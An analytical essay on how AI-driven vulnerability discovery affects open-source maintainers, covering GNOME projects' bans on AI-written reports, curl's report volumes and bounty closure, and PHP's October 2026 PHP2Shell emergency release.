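Those who refuse AI-written reports object less to their number than to who has to deal with them. An anonymous volunteer developer commented on Catanzaro's June post that a user can generate a false report in moments, while a maintainer may need hours to dismiss it. Funk (2026) made a similar point on oss-security, adding that AI reports are often wordy and exaggerate how serious a bug is. Wheeler remarked that people should be open to truth wherever it comes from. Schwartz (2026) replied that maintainers are open to it as long as they don't have to spend most of their time separating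 it from the rest. He thinks the technology companies that belong to the Linux Foundation are the ones putting users at risk.

Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, asks for a complete ban across GNOME. He argues that reviewing chatbot output without pay, for the benefit of a few corporations, will not attract young people to the project, and that the damage language models do to workers, society and the environment conflicts with GNOME's humanist spirit. He does not discuss the accuracy of reports. He concedes that nobody can enforce the ban, but wants it as a public statement of what kind of contribution is welcome.

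Better reports would not answer this kind of objection. One maintainer who commented on the June post asked whether a project should also accept a valid report written by forced labour. Catanzaro replies that refusing on principle harms other people, since a ban on valid reports makes the software less safe and punishes its users. Someone who believes that using AI does serious harm could accept this and still refuse, as people accept other harms to avoid taking part in a wrong. But the maintainer then decides for users who may not share that belief and usually don't know about the choice.

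Copyright is the weakest of the reasons for refusing AI-written reports. Sophie's wording cites likely copyright violations, which are a real concern for code because a project distributes the code it accepts under its own licence. But a maintainer uses a report to find the vulnerability, and none of its text has to enter the program. The concern applies only if the reporter attaches a patch, as some do.

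The two sides agree more about labour than the tone of their dispute suggests. Catanzaro says that volunteers have no obligation to fix anything, and that fixing flaws for large companies that give nothing back is basically free labour. He asks only that they accept reports. The anonymous volunteer would accept an AI-written report from a researcher who first made contact and explained the problem. Other commenters proposed letting people use AI to find flaws if they understand the flaws and write the reports themselves. Catanzaro answers that rewriting 100 reports would take months, and that most reporters would instead move on to another project or publish their findings elsewhere. Two months of full-time work would be more than three hours a report, which sounds high for a short summary but plausible for a full account with evidence. Catanzaro says he might write a quick summary himself.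 A summary in the reporter's own words, with the AI's analysis available on request, would probably satisfy many of the maintainers who object to wasted time, though not those who object to AI itself.

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, gives a reason to ignore outside reports that doesn't depend on disliking AI. Valsorda, who once led the Go programming language's security team, used to teach that maintainers must answer every vulnerability report because the reporter was offering rare insight and keeping it secret. Now both maintainers and attackers can get the same findings from a model, which makes outside reports much less valuable. Sorting a model's output takes about as much effort as sorting an inbox. On this view, a project that runs its own scans loses little by ignoring its inbox. A project that refuses AI on principle will presumably not run scans,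 so Valsorda's argument doesn't justify ignoring the reports it receives.

### Refusing AI-written code and refusing AI-written reports

Several projects with a reputation for refusing AI restrict only what people may add to the software. Marques da Costa (2026) noted on a Debian mailing list that the Linux distribution elementary OS does not accept AI-generated code or design. GNOME refuses AI-written desktop add-ons in its official extension collection, according to Notebookcheck. NetBSD, an operating system, decided in 2024 to treat code from language models as tainted and exclude it unless its core team approves. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, banned contributions containing AI output in 2025 but let people use AI for analysis and debugging.

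Other projects have broader rules. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, banned all AI-assisted "content" in 2024, but it is unclear whether that includes bug reports. In 2025 the developers of the Zig programming language went as far as Loupe and banned language models for issues and comments as well as code. Projects often revise these rules, so any of them may have changed since.

The clearest cases of refusing reports are therefore Loupe, the GNOME projects that copied its wording, and Zig in its 2025 rules. The maintainers of pkgconf, a tool that helps programmers find installed libraries, have rules that sound angry, but as Schwartz quotes them, they welcome reports on their own terms. They threaten to ban any organisation that imposes a deadline on them or sends so many machine-generated reports that the work of reviewing falls on them. A careful researcher could still send pkgconf one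 AI-assisted finding, but sending it to Loupe would break Loupe's rule.

Bad code can harm everyone who installs it, and someone has to maintain even good code for years. A bad report wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it. A project can therefore have good reasons to refuse AI-written code and still accept AI-written reports, and Catanzaro asked GNOME's projects to take this position.

### What a refusal changes

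Attackers can scan public code anyway, so a ban on AI-written reports hinders only the researchers who would have told the maintainers what they found. Catanzaro predicted that experienced researchers would read and respect the policy, while careless ones would never read it and would keep sending reports. If so, a ban makes the remaining reports worse on average. The anonymous volunteer took nearly the opposite view. Maintainers notice AI only when someone has lazily pasted its output, the volunteer argued, so in practice a ban removes careless reports and lets careful ones through. Neither offers data. The volunteer's view holds only if careful researchers are willing to break the written rule or rewrite everything, which seems doubtful for people who expect no reward.

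No one knows how many flaws stay hidden because of the bans, but a scan of another GNOME project gives some idea of what a scanner can find. Red Hat hired the company AISLE to scan several GNOME projects, including GLib, a basic library that nearly all GNOME software uses. Catanzaro calls GLib one of GNOME's best-maintained projects. According to him, the scan produced 118 findings. The maintainers agreed that 46 of them were ordinary bugs, all based on one misunderstanding about files that a program has to trust anyway. Some of the remaining 72 were duplicates. GLib has an unusually large number of entry points and is written in C, where small mistakes often become vulnerabilities. Loupe's developers use Rust, which prevents most memory errors, so a similar scan would probably find much less there. Catanzaro expects a Rust project to have about a tenth as many vulnerabilities as a comparable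 one in C. The bans probably matter most in older C projects that adopted Loupe's wording.

Reports also inform people other than the maintainer. When Catanzaro published a report and requested a CVE, occasional contributors sometimes tried to fix the flaw, and distributions could see that they had a problem. Accepting reports is therefore useful to downstream users even if the maintainer never fixes anything, and a ban can remove that benefit unless someone publishes the report elsewhere.

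Catanzaro's long argument against the bans cites no attack that succeeded because of one. That is weak evidence that the bans are harmless, because most of the reports they affected were less than a year old and victims of desktop attacks seldom learn which flaw let the attacker in. Even Catanzaro ranks software flaws well behind phishing and malicious programs as a danger to users. The case that refusing reports is risky rests on an argument about what attackers can do, and nobody has measured the risk.

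### What downstream users can do

Most people who run GNOME get it from a distribution, which makes most of the practical choices. Users can stop opening files from strangers in an application, but only if they know that its maintainers refuse AI-written reports. Rainbolt (2026) asked on oss-security for a list of such projects and suggested that distributions mark them as ineligible for security support. Rainbolt (2026) later explained that he did not object to rejecting AI, but expected the latest versions of these programs to contain more unrepaired flaws than usual. A public list would also help attackers choose targets, as the visible car protection in Mexico did for thieves.

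A distribution can patch its own copy of the software, and Bachmeyer (2026) noted that distributions already do this to some extent. The patch protects the distribution's users from the flaw whatever the maintainer thinks of AI. But the distribution has to reapply it to each new release, and may have to do so permanently if the project refuses AI-written code. GamingOnLinux (2025) reported that Fedora, which ships GNOME, allows AI-assisted contributions if the contributor takes responsibility for them. A Fedora packager could therefore write a patch with AI and ship it to Fedora's users, but be unable to submit it to the project that has the flaw.

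A group of users could instead fork the project and maintain the copy together. Open-source licences allow this, and pkgconf's maintainers accept forks under a different name. Obenour (2026) thinks temporary forks may be necessary where security fixes arrive faster than the original project can review them, but warns that they are very discouraging for its maintainers. Giving outside security specialists the right to change the original code would avoid the split, but it requires trust that takes a long time to build. Maintainers have reason to be careful about granting that right. Bachmeyer recalled that complaints about poor maintenance were part of the campaign by which an attacker calling himself "Jia Tan" became a co-maintainer of the compression tool xz. The attacker later hid a back door in it, which was discovered in 2024.

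A fork also inherits the original's flaws. When researchers found that a malicious PDF could run code through GNOME's document viewer Evince, the flaw also affected Atril and Xreader, two viewers descended from it. The maintainers of each version have to learn of such a flaw and fix it.

Isolating a program is often easier than repairing it. Obenour expects many existing programs to end up running only on trusted input or inside a strong sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking in. But sandboxes have flaws too. A German public agency paid Codean Labs to audit GNOME's security, and the audit found two ways to escape Flatpak, which many Linux users rely on to isolate applications. Catanzaro doubted that AI would have found them.

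Catanzaro proposed that GNOME as a whole drop the dependency. How much pressure this puts on a project depends on what else uses it. GNOME could replace an image viewer fairly easily, because few other programs need it. A library that dozens of applications call is much harder to remove, since all of them would need changes. The threat is therefore strongest against projects where a refusal exposes the fewest people. In the weakest-link model, replacing the least protected component would raise the security of the whole system, but only if the substitute is better protected.

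GNOME also needs maintainers. According to the news item by yorshka (2026), *Эммануэль Басси покидает GNOME* ("Emmanuele Bassi leaves GNOME"), Bassi was the leading or only developer of many components and asked the community to take them over. One of them was gobject-introspection, where Red Hat's scan produced its 46 mistaken findings. These are still real bugs, and Catanzaro wants someone to fix them.

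## curl: what AI reports cost the people who receive them

The two sides at GNOME disagreed about how much work AI-written reports cause, and neither had many figures. The curl project has better figures because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has counted its security reports for years. His counts show how the number and quality of reports changed as AI improved. curl is a command-line tool and library for moving data across the internet. Stenberg, who has worked on it full time since 2019, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and printers. No company owns curl, and seven people handled its security reports in 2025.

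### From false reports to too many good ones

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, through a company called HackerOne that runs such bounty programmes. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports in the first five and a half years. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs, and 65% described neither. The bad reports bothered him little, because the worst ones took only minutes to dismiss. He worried more about long, well-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, which could take a long time to disprove.

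AI made such reports easy to produce. LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, describes one from May 2025 that claimed to show a new way to attack curl. It included a demonstration and debugger output, but the output was fake and the function it cited as flawed did not exist. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July about a fifth of the year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning careless AI output, and only about 5% of all submissions had proved genuine.

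Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. He suspected that the money attracted people who had little to lose by sending a bad report. But this seems to be only part of the explanation. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby's and Node's, saw no meaningful increase in reports while curl's rose sharply.

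Stenberg objected to people who pasted a model's answer into a report without checking it, not to using AI to find bugs. In his slides from the day after the bounty closed, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), he credits AI tools with more than 100 fixes in curl and names two companies, Aisle and ZeroPath, that the project worked with.

Reports became less frequent in February, and their quality improved in March. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that slop was no longer a problem, although nearly every report now involved AI. Among reports that did not describe vulnerabilities, a larger share identified real bugs. AI models were improving in the same months, so nobody can say how much of the change came from ending payments for reports.

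| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | About 6 a month | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. If 15% were real, that would mean four or five vulnerabilities a month instead of one. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his days on the reports. He had to verify each claim and judge its importance. A real flaw also needed a patch, an investigation of when it entered the code, and a public advisory. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release, a record for the project. All the vulnerabilities found in the previous few years had been rated LOW or MEDIUM, the two lowest of curl's four severity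 levels.

### Who pays for a report

When a maintainer ignores a flaw, users bear the risk. Careless reports also create an externality, but maintainers bear it, because they spend hours on a report that took the sender minutes. Stenberg points out that an almost unlimited number of people can report problems to a handful of overloaded maintainers.

Maintainers' time, unlike a patch, gets used up, since an hour spent on one report is not available for another. People tend to overuse such resources, as in a fishing ground open to anyone, where each boat counts its own catch and ignores what it takes from the rest.

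If a sender needs five minutes to produce a report with AI, and values the credit for a confirmed vulnerability as much as ten hours of work, sending the report is worthwhile when it has better than one chance in 120 of being right. If only one report in 100 is right, and the maintainers need five hours to check each one, they spend 500 hours for every real flaw. The sender has no reason to consider those hours.

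Published estimates of checking time are rough. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, estimates two to eight hours of unbudgeted time. Stenberg's 2025 estimate is consistent with this. He wrote that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, so a single false report could use up all of that time.

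*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. If each message takes two to eight hours, the monthly work grows from between 18 and 72 hours to between 140 and 560. With a full-time month of 160 hours, that is an increase from less than half of one person's job to between about one and three and a half jobs. Some of these messages are only enquiries, so the true figure may be near the lower end.

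Suppose a team has 100 hours a month for security and needs four hours to check a report. Checking nine reports takes 36 hours and leaves 64 for repairs. If 70 reports arrive, the team can check only 25. If 15% of reports are real, it would confirm about four flaws a month instead of one, but would have no time to fix them. The 45 unchecked reports would contain about seven more.

### The same pressure elsewhere

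More than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Git and Python, told Stenberg in April that they were seeing the same trend. He called his poll unscientific, and it reached only people who happened to see his question. Poireault reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers who ran the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

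When flaws are easy to find, a second report of the same flaw adds little protection, but someone still has to read it and recognise it as a duplicate. Private reporting adds to this work because researchers cannot see what others have already reported. Duplicates can still help maintainers decide what to fix first. If two researchers independently find the same flaw within a week, an attacker could probably find it too, so it may deserve an earlier fix.

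Poor-quality reports are still a problem for some projects. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026, because automated submissions had risen sharply and the vast majority were invalid. Even with its resources, Google preferred this to sorting the reports. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, the programme covered software such as the Go programming language, and Google promised an update in early 2027. Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, which fits Stenberg's suspicion about money.

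The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about changes to code, not vulnerability reports. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that respondents estimated about a quarter of the changes they receive to be low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' main worry. These estimates are impressions, and they combine poor work with AI-generated work, some of which is good. Three in four maintainers also used AI to help check what came in. About a third of projects had a policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and a tenth banned them.

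### Making senders bear more of the cost

The usual remedy for overuse is to charge for use. In the earlier example, suppose the sender had to leave a deposit worth one hour of work, which the project kept if the report was false. Sending a report would then be worthwhile only if it had at least about a one in ten chance of being right, instead of one in 120. Maintainers would spend, on average, at most about 50 hours per real flaw.

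Stenberg has so far declined to charge reporters. Handling international payments and disputes would create more work, and a fee would stop some people who had found real flaws. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but the reporter can open a new account, so some programmes block or limit newcomers. Most of curl's reports come from people who have never reported to it before, so a strict rule based on their record with curl would exclude most senders, including the good ones.

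*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models how such rules affect a software vendor that pays for reports. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find each severe flaw. Researchers take part only if their expected gain covers the effort the rules require, while attackers avoid that effort because they never use the reporting platform. Stricter rules reduce the number of researchers, so attackers find flaws first more often, but the vendor has fewer reports to process.

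In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. If processing reports cost nothing, the rules would raise the vendor's total costs by 9%. The vendor gains from the rules only if the cost of processing reports exceeds a threshold, which rises with the vendor's loss from a successful attack. A volunteer project loses little when attackers exploit its code, so it would welcome such rules at a much lower workload than its users would.

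The model probably undervalues deposits in one respect. It assumes that the number of reports increases with the effort experts put into searching, so it leaves out people who send unchecked AI output in bulk. A deposit would discourage these people most, because their reports are wrong most often.

A project can also ask for a tested fix with each report. Stenberg found proposed code changes easier to handle than reports, because about 200 automated jobs test a change before a person has to look at it. A small project may have no such tests, and even good tests can pass a fix that removes only part of a flaw. Asking for a fix turns away people who can find a flaw but not repair it. The Linux Foundation survey also suggests that large projects already receive many poor code changes.

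Judging scanning programmes by how many accepted fixes they produce per hour of maintainers' time would also help. Suppose checking a report takes four hours and repairing a real flaw takes ten. If 5% of reports are real, 100 reports take 450 hours and produce five fixes, or one every 90 hours. If 15% are real, maintainers get one fix about every 37 hours. If senders tested their findings so that half were real, and attached patches that took two hours to review, maintainers would get one every ten hours.

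The cost model in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* also divides total cost, including maintainers' review, by the number of real vulnerabilities. But it treats checking a finding as the sender's work, and curl's worst reporters skipped that step. Counting fixes also rewards senders more for many minor flaws than for one serious flaw that takes weeks to find.

curl's own rules now rely on requests more than penalties. curl pays no rewards and does not handle reports sent by email. It asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text, but it does not ban the use of AI. Reporters should submit LOW and MEDIUM flaws publicly, ideally with a fix, while HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private until a release contains the repair. Publishing minor flaws lets outsiders help and lets later reporters check for duplicates. It also gives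 attackers time to read about a flaw before users can install the fix.

### Can a project ignore its reports?

Valsorda sees little value in outside reports now that anyone can run a model. He also thinks strangers can't help much with triage, since the maintainers have to check their claims anyway. He at first thought curl went too far when it stopped accepting reports for a month, but while writing his essay he found he no longer had an argument against the pause.

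curl's later experience provides a reply. Few projects have had more scanning, and Claude Mythos Preview's first scan of curl found only one flaw, of LOW severity. Yet in the autumn of 2026 curl received a report of a HIGH one, only its third since 2021. Stenberg moved the next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October, to fix it along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities. He did not announce how the reporter had found it. Whatever the method, the curl team learned of the flaw from a report, so a project that scans its own code can still lose something by ignoring its inbox.

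The pause that Valsorda had questioned ran from 1 July to 3 August 2026. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes rested maintainers who had time again for features and documentation. Stenberg knew of no emergency, and said it would surprise him if attackers had gained an advantage, though it was too early to tell. With just over one report a day and 15% of them real, the pause probably delayed reports of about five vulnerabilities by up to a month. The expected harm was probably small, because almost all of curl's recent flaws had been minor and many users take longer than a month to install a fix.

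But the harm could have been greater if whoever found the HIGH-severity flaw had tried to report it on 1 July. Keeping the inbox open only for emergencies would be hard, because reporters usually rate their findings several degrees more serious than the curl team does.

Stenberg had also promised to keep supporting paying customers during the pause, but no new ones signed up. He concluded that commercial users were not worried. Free-riding could also explain the lack of signups, since each company could hope that another would pay. Large companies may also need more than a month to approve a contract.

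Turning reports away is reasonable for a project when checking them takes time from repairing known flaws, especially if the project scans its own code and stops accepting reports only for a short, announced period. Users lose more if the project has no other way to learn of its flaws, or if it refuses reports permanently, as some GNOME projects do with AI-written ones. Even a reasonable refusal can hurt users, because they bear the risk of a decision that saves the maintainers time. Checking the reports that curl would have received in July would have taken about 130 hours, at four hours each. One engineer who knew the code could have done that in a month if any company that uses curl had paid for it.

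## PHP, October 2026: a known flaw left unfixed

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build the pages visitors see. WordPress, Drupal and many online shops depend on it, and by some estimates more than 70% of websites use it. PHP had an outside audit in 2024 and several AI-assisted scans in 2026, and its developers did not refuse AI-written reports, as some GNOME maintainers do, or close their inbox for a month, as curl did. Even so, on 21 October 2026 the project had to rush out fixes for two critical flaws. One of its developers had noticed signs of one of them two years earlier.

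### From the audit to the emergency release

The fullest account is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), which The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, published on the day of the release. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, had earlier paid for an audit of PHP's code. The security company Quarkslab spent two months on it. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* lists 27 findings, of which 17 affected security and three were severe. The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code.

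While fixing one of these findings, a developer on contract to the Foundation noticed a separate flaw in how PHP manages memory. In theory an attacker could have exploited it, but nobody found a way, and the team gave priority to flaws with clear consequences. The team drafted several fixes, and *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each. One would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to knock servers offline, and another would have forced changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The security team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

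In 2026 the Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, a funder of open-source security, to scan PHP with Claude Mythos. PHP also joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. The security company Calif began an audit under this programme on 30 July, and on 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over a server through the memory flaw. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz described further ways to attack it on 24 August. From 11 August the repair was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, and they finished it in ten weeks. The release also repaired a related flaw in how PHP handles errors. Both flaws could let someone without an account run code on a server, and people soon called the pair PHP2Shell.

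The project planned to release the patches on 22 October and had sent them in advance to the distributors that package PHP, so that all updates would be ready at the same time. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the identifiers of the two flaws began circulating online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. It did not release the patches immediately because distributors were still preparing their packages, and many users would have had no easy way to update. Five hours after the leak began, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation believes they sped up others' attempts to build an attack.

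According to the Foundation, the software company Chainguard broke the embargo early on 21 October by publishing packages that contained the fix. Chainguard did not respond to requests for comment (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). If the Foundation is right, Chainguard's customers were safe a few hours sooner, but all other PHP users faced extra risk because attackers could study the fix before those users received it. This is also an externality, although here the harm came from patching early.

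### Who bore the cost

Anyone who ran a PHP server had to act that day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators trying to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm it was installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many sites had gone offline before the patches came out. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites for a time, and some Japanese banks went offline. Neither these organisations nor their customers had any part in the security team's decisions.

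Some users could not install the fix because the patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later, while the flaws affect every version since 5.4, released in 2012. Greig cites a count by VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, which found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, reported a version that the PHP project no longer updates. Only 85,000, fewer than 2%, had been on the newest release available before the emergency. Cisco Talos' *Two critical RCEs in PHP core* (2026) estimates that about half of PHP systems will not receive a patch.

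Talos's estimate may differ from VirusTotal's 15% because many servers hide their version number, and the count of 758,000 includes only those that reveal it. An address can also host anywhere from one website to thousands. The true share is uncertain, since Talos calls its estimate initial and some Linux distributions fix old versions themselves. Owners of these systems can still protect themselves by moving to a newer PHP, but this may require rewriting parts of an old website.

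The two-year delay made this group larger. PHP 8.1 received security updates until the end of 2025, so a fix finished by then could have reached its users through an ordinary update. By October 2026, they had to change versions during an emergency.

PHP also runs inside many devices. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria listed home routers, network storage boxes and Cisco appliances among the products that contain it. Owners generally have to wait for the manufacturer to adopt the patch, and many do not know their devices run PHP. Sanabria considered these devices a low risk as long as they were not exposed to untrusted networks.

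Another flaw became public two days after the October release, and its fix came only in November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). This was apparently the flaw that the Foundation had said needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings and had left for a routine release to fix (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). On 19 November the project patched seven critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), so users who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

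### Was the reaction excessive?

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of mass activity to shortly after their release. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts. But by 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity agency.

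People who think the alarm was overdone can argue that hundreds of organisations took their own services down to avoid attacks that hardly anyone could carry out. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, reports that dozens of experts told Recorded Future News on 23 October that no attempt had worked. Most of the published attack programs succeeded only under ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack but later retracted the report.

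Confirmed successes followed within days, but they were few. On 24 October decoy servers belonging to Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded attackers running commands through the memory flaw. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports Karimi's warning that the decoys had a configuration that favours the attack. On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added both flaws, in entries that named no victims, to its KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the fix.

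The most serious report came from the Israeli security company Dream, which says that a Chinese group chose 240 targets from a list of about 19,000 firewalls and compromised 24 of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Two belonged to an organisation with ties to the US government, and the attackers went further into its network. They needed a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control. Dream's report is the only source for these details, and the US agency declined to comment on it. By then, the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful uses of the PHP flaws.

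By the end of October, exploitation of PHP2Shell had been confirmed, but mass attacks had not (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The outcome still looked mild enough on 3 December for *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) to ask whether the emergency had been real or "mass hysteria".

Defenders of the reaction say the danger was real even though the damage was small. Wiz's researchers maintain that the impact "cannot be overstated" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). John Hultquist of Google had no evidence of widespread successful attacks but called the threat "viable and very serious". Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the embargo with preventing many break-ins and adds that "we got lucky" because the flaws were hard to exploit. Sanabria points out that Calif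 and the security company Trail of Bits apparently had working attacks and kept them private. Sanabria also hoped that the publicity had helped people get support for urgent patching.

The small number of victims doesn't show whether shutting down was worthwhile, since attacks may have failed partly because so many people patched or shut down in time. It is better to judge each operator's decision by what they could know on 21 October. Suppose a day offline costs a bank 100,000 and a break-in would cost it 20 million. Closing for the day is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than half a percentage point. With a critical flaw, a leaked video and no packaged update yet, closing was a reasonable bet for a bank. The case for closing was much weaker for a small site with little to steal, and it weakened for everyone once the update was available and experts had reported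 how hard the attack was.

### Does finding flaws help?

In a 2004 workshop paper that became a journal article in 2005, the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes is a good idea. He argued that finding a flaw before attackers do, the usual advice to defenders, prevents harm only if an attacker would probably have found it too. If no attacker would have, the flaw was harmless, and publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. People who install the fix are safe, but those who don't are in more danger than before.

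The argument comes down to one inequality. Let A be the harm that attackers do if they find the flaw first and use it in secret. Let B be the harm to people who have not installed the fix once it is public, and let p be the chance that attackers would find the flaw on their own. If defenders find the flaw and publish a fix, the harm is B. If they don't look, there is a chance p that attackers use the flaw in secret until somebody notices, after which the fix comes out anyway. The average harm is then p(A + B). Looking is better if

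p > B / (A + B).

If secret attacks would do three times as much harm as attacks after publication, looking does more good than harm when p is above 25%. Whether looking is worthwhile then depends on rediscovery, the chance that two parties find the same flaw independently.

When people still did most of the searching, researchers tried to measure how often different parties independently find the same flaw. Andy Ozment (2005) found that about 8% of the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins had more than one independent finder. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in browsers and the Android phone system, and concluded that a second party finds 15–20% of flaws within a year. The RAND Corporation (2017) obtained data on about 200 secret attack programs that a private group had collected over 14 years. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a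 given stock of secret flaws within a year.

The figures differ partly because Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports from people searching the same popular programs for rewards, while RAND's flaws belonged to specialists who had reason to choose ones that others would miss. The chance of rediscovery passes 25% after about five years at RAND's rate, and in less than two at the lower of the rates from Herr and colleagues. If the harms are as in the example, searching old code that will stay in use for a decade would be justified at either rate.

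Four outside teams found the PHP memory flaw in 2026: Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits. The first three reported it within two weeks of each other. This suggests a much higher rate of rediscovery than the older studies do, but it is a single case, and it became famous partly because several teams had found the flaw. A reliable estimate would have to include flaws that only one team found. The teams were also not fully independent, since Calif was working in an OpenAI programme and similar models tend to find similar things. But this overlap matters as much as true independence for predicting what attackers will find, because they can use similar models too.

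It is less clear whether any attacker found the flaw without help. Amazon dates the first attempt it saw to exploit the flaw to 17 October, when the details were still secret. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaw themselves. By then the details had gone to many organisations that were preparing updates, so theft is plausible. Dream thinks the Chinese group it describes wrote its own attack program, but the attacks it gives dates for came after the patches, so they show only that the group could turn public information into an attack.

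The emergency supports Rescorla's point that publication causes harm. Most attempts came after the release and mainly threatened people who could not or did not update. But if attackers had found the flaw first, everyone would have been exposed, including those people. Several teams found the same flaw within two weeks, so p was probably high by August 2026, and publishing the fix was clearly right.

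The case for fixing the memory flaw was less clear in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, the chance that an attacker would work it out seemed low, and every repair had definite drawbacks. Rescorla's reasoning could have justified leaving it alone for the time being. But that chance rose as AI models improved, and the flaw remained. Sistany notices the same weakness in security certificates. Evaluators may certify a product with known flaws if exploiting them would take an attacker too much time and skill. They reassess the product when it changes, but nothing prompts them to do so when attacks become easier. A decision to leave a flaw unfixed needs a review date, and PHP's security team does not seem to have set one.

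Rescorla also doubted that removing one flaw makes much difference when a program contains many, since attackers can use another. PHP's seven critical patches in November could mean that many flaws remain, or they could be a burst caused by many people suddenly searching the same code, with fewer to come. Ozment and Schechter found in a 2006 study of the OpenBSD operating system that its supply of old flaws shrank slowly over seven and a half years. A month of data is too little to tell which pattern PHP will follow.

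### Expert time and unfinished repairs

Chlipala argues that little-known software used to be protected because expert time was scarce. This only partly explains why the memory flaw stayed harmless for so long. PHP is not the kind of neglected software he mainly has in mind, since most of the web runs on it and attacking it was always worth an expert's time. It seems to have been protected by the difficulty of the work, because few people knew the engine well enough to turn a memory fault into a takeover. Calif's researcher did so within twelve days of starting an audit. Chlipala's argument therefore applies to flaws that are hard to exploit in popular software as well as to easy ones in obscure software.

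Chlipala also expects defenders to gain, because they can scan their own code before they release it. He recommends formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to rule out a whole kind of error permanently. Scanning did help the wider PHP community. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*, from mid-2026, describes scans of more than 300 widely used PHP packages, which led to nearly a hundred public fixes. The engineer in charge had found little time for PHP itself, where reports were harder to work through.

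Sistany accepts Chlipala's argument but thinks that it stops too early. Once finding flaws is cheap, what matters is the share of them that a team fixes before it ships a product:

coverage = vulnerabilities fixed / vulnerabilities identified.

Sistany calls this release coverage. A flaw counts as identified once someone has confirmed it, removed duplicates and tied it to the version about to ship. It counts as fixed only when it is gone from the product, so a setting that makes an attack harder does not qualify. The team must also publish how widely it scanned, since it could otherwise raise its coverage by looking for fewer flaws. Sistany calls this problem a version of Rescorla's objection.

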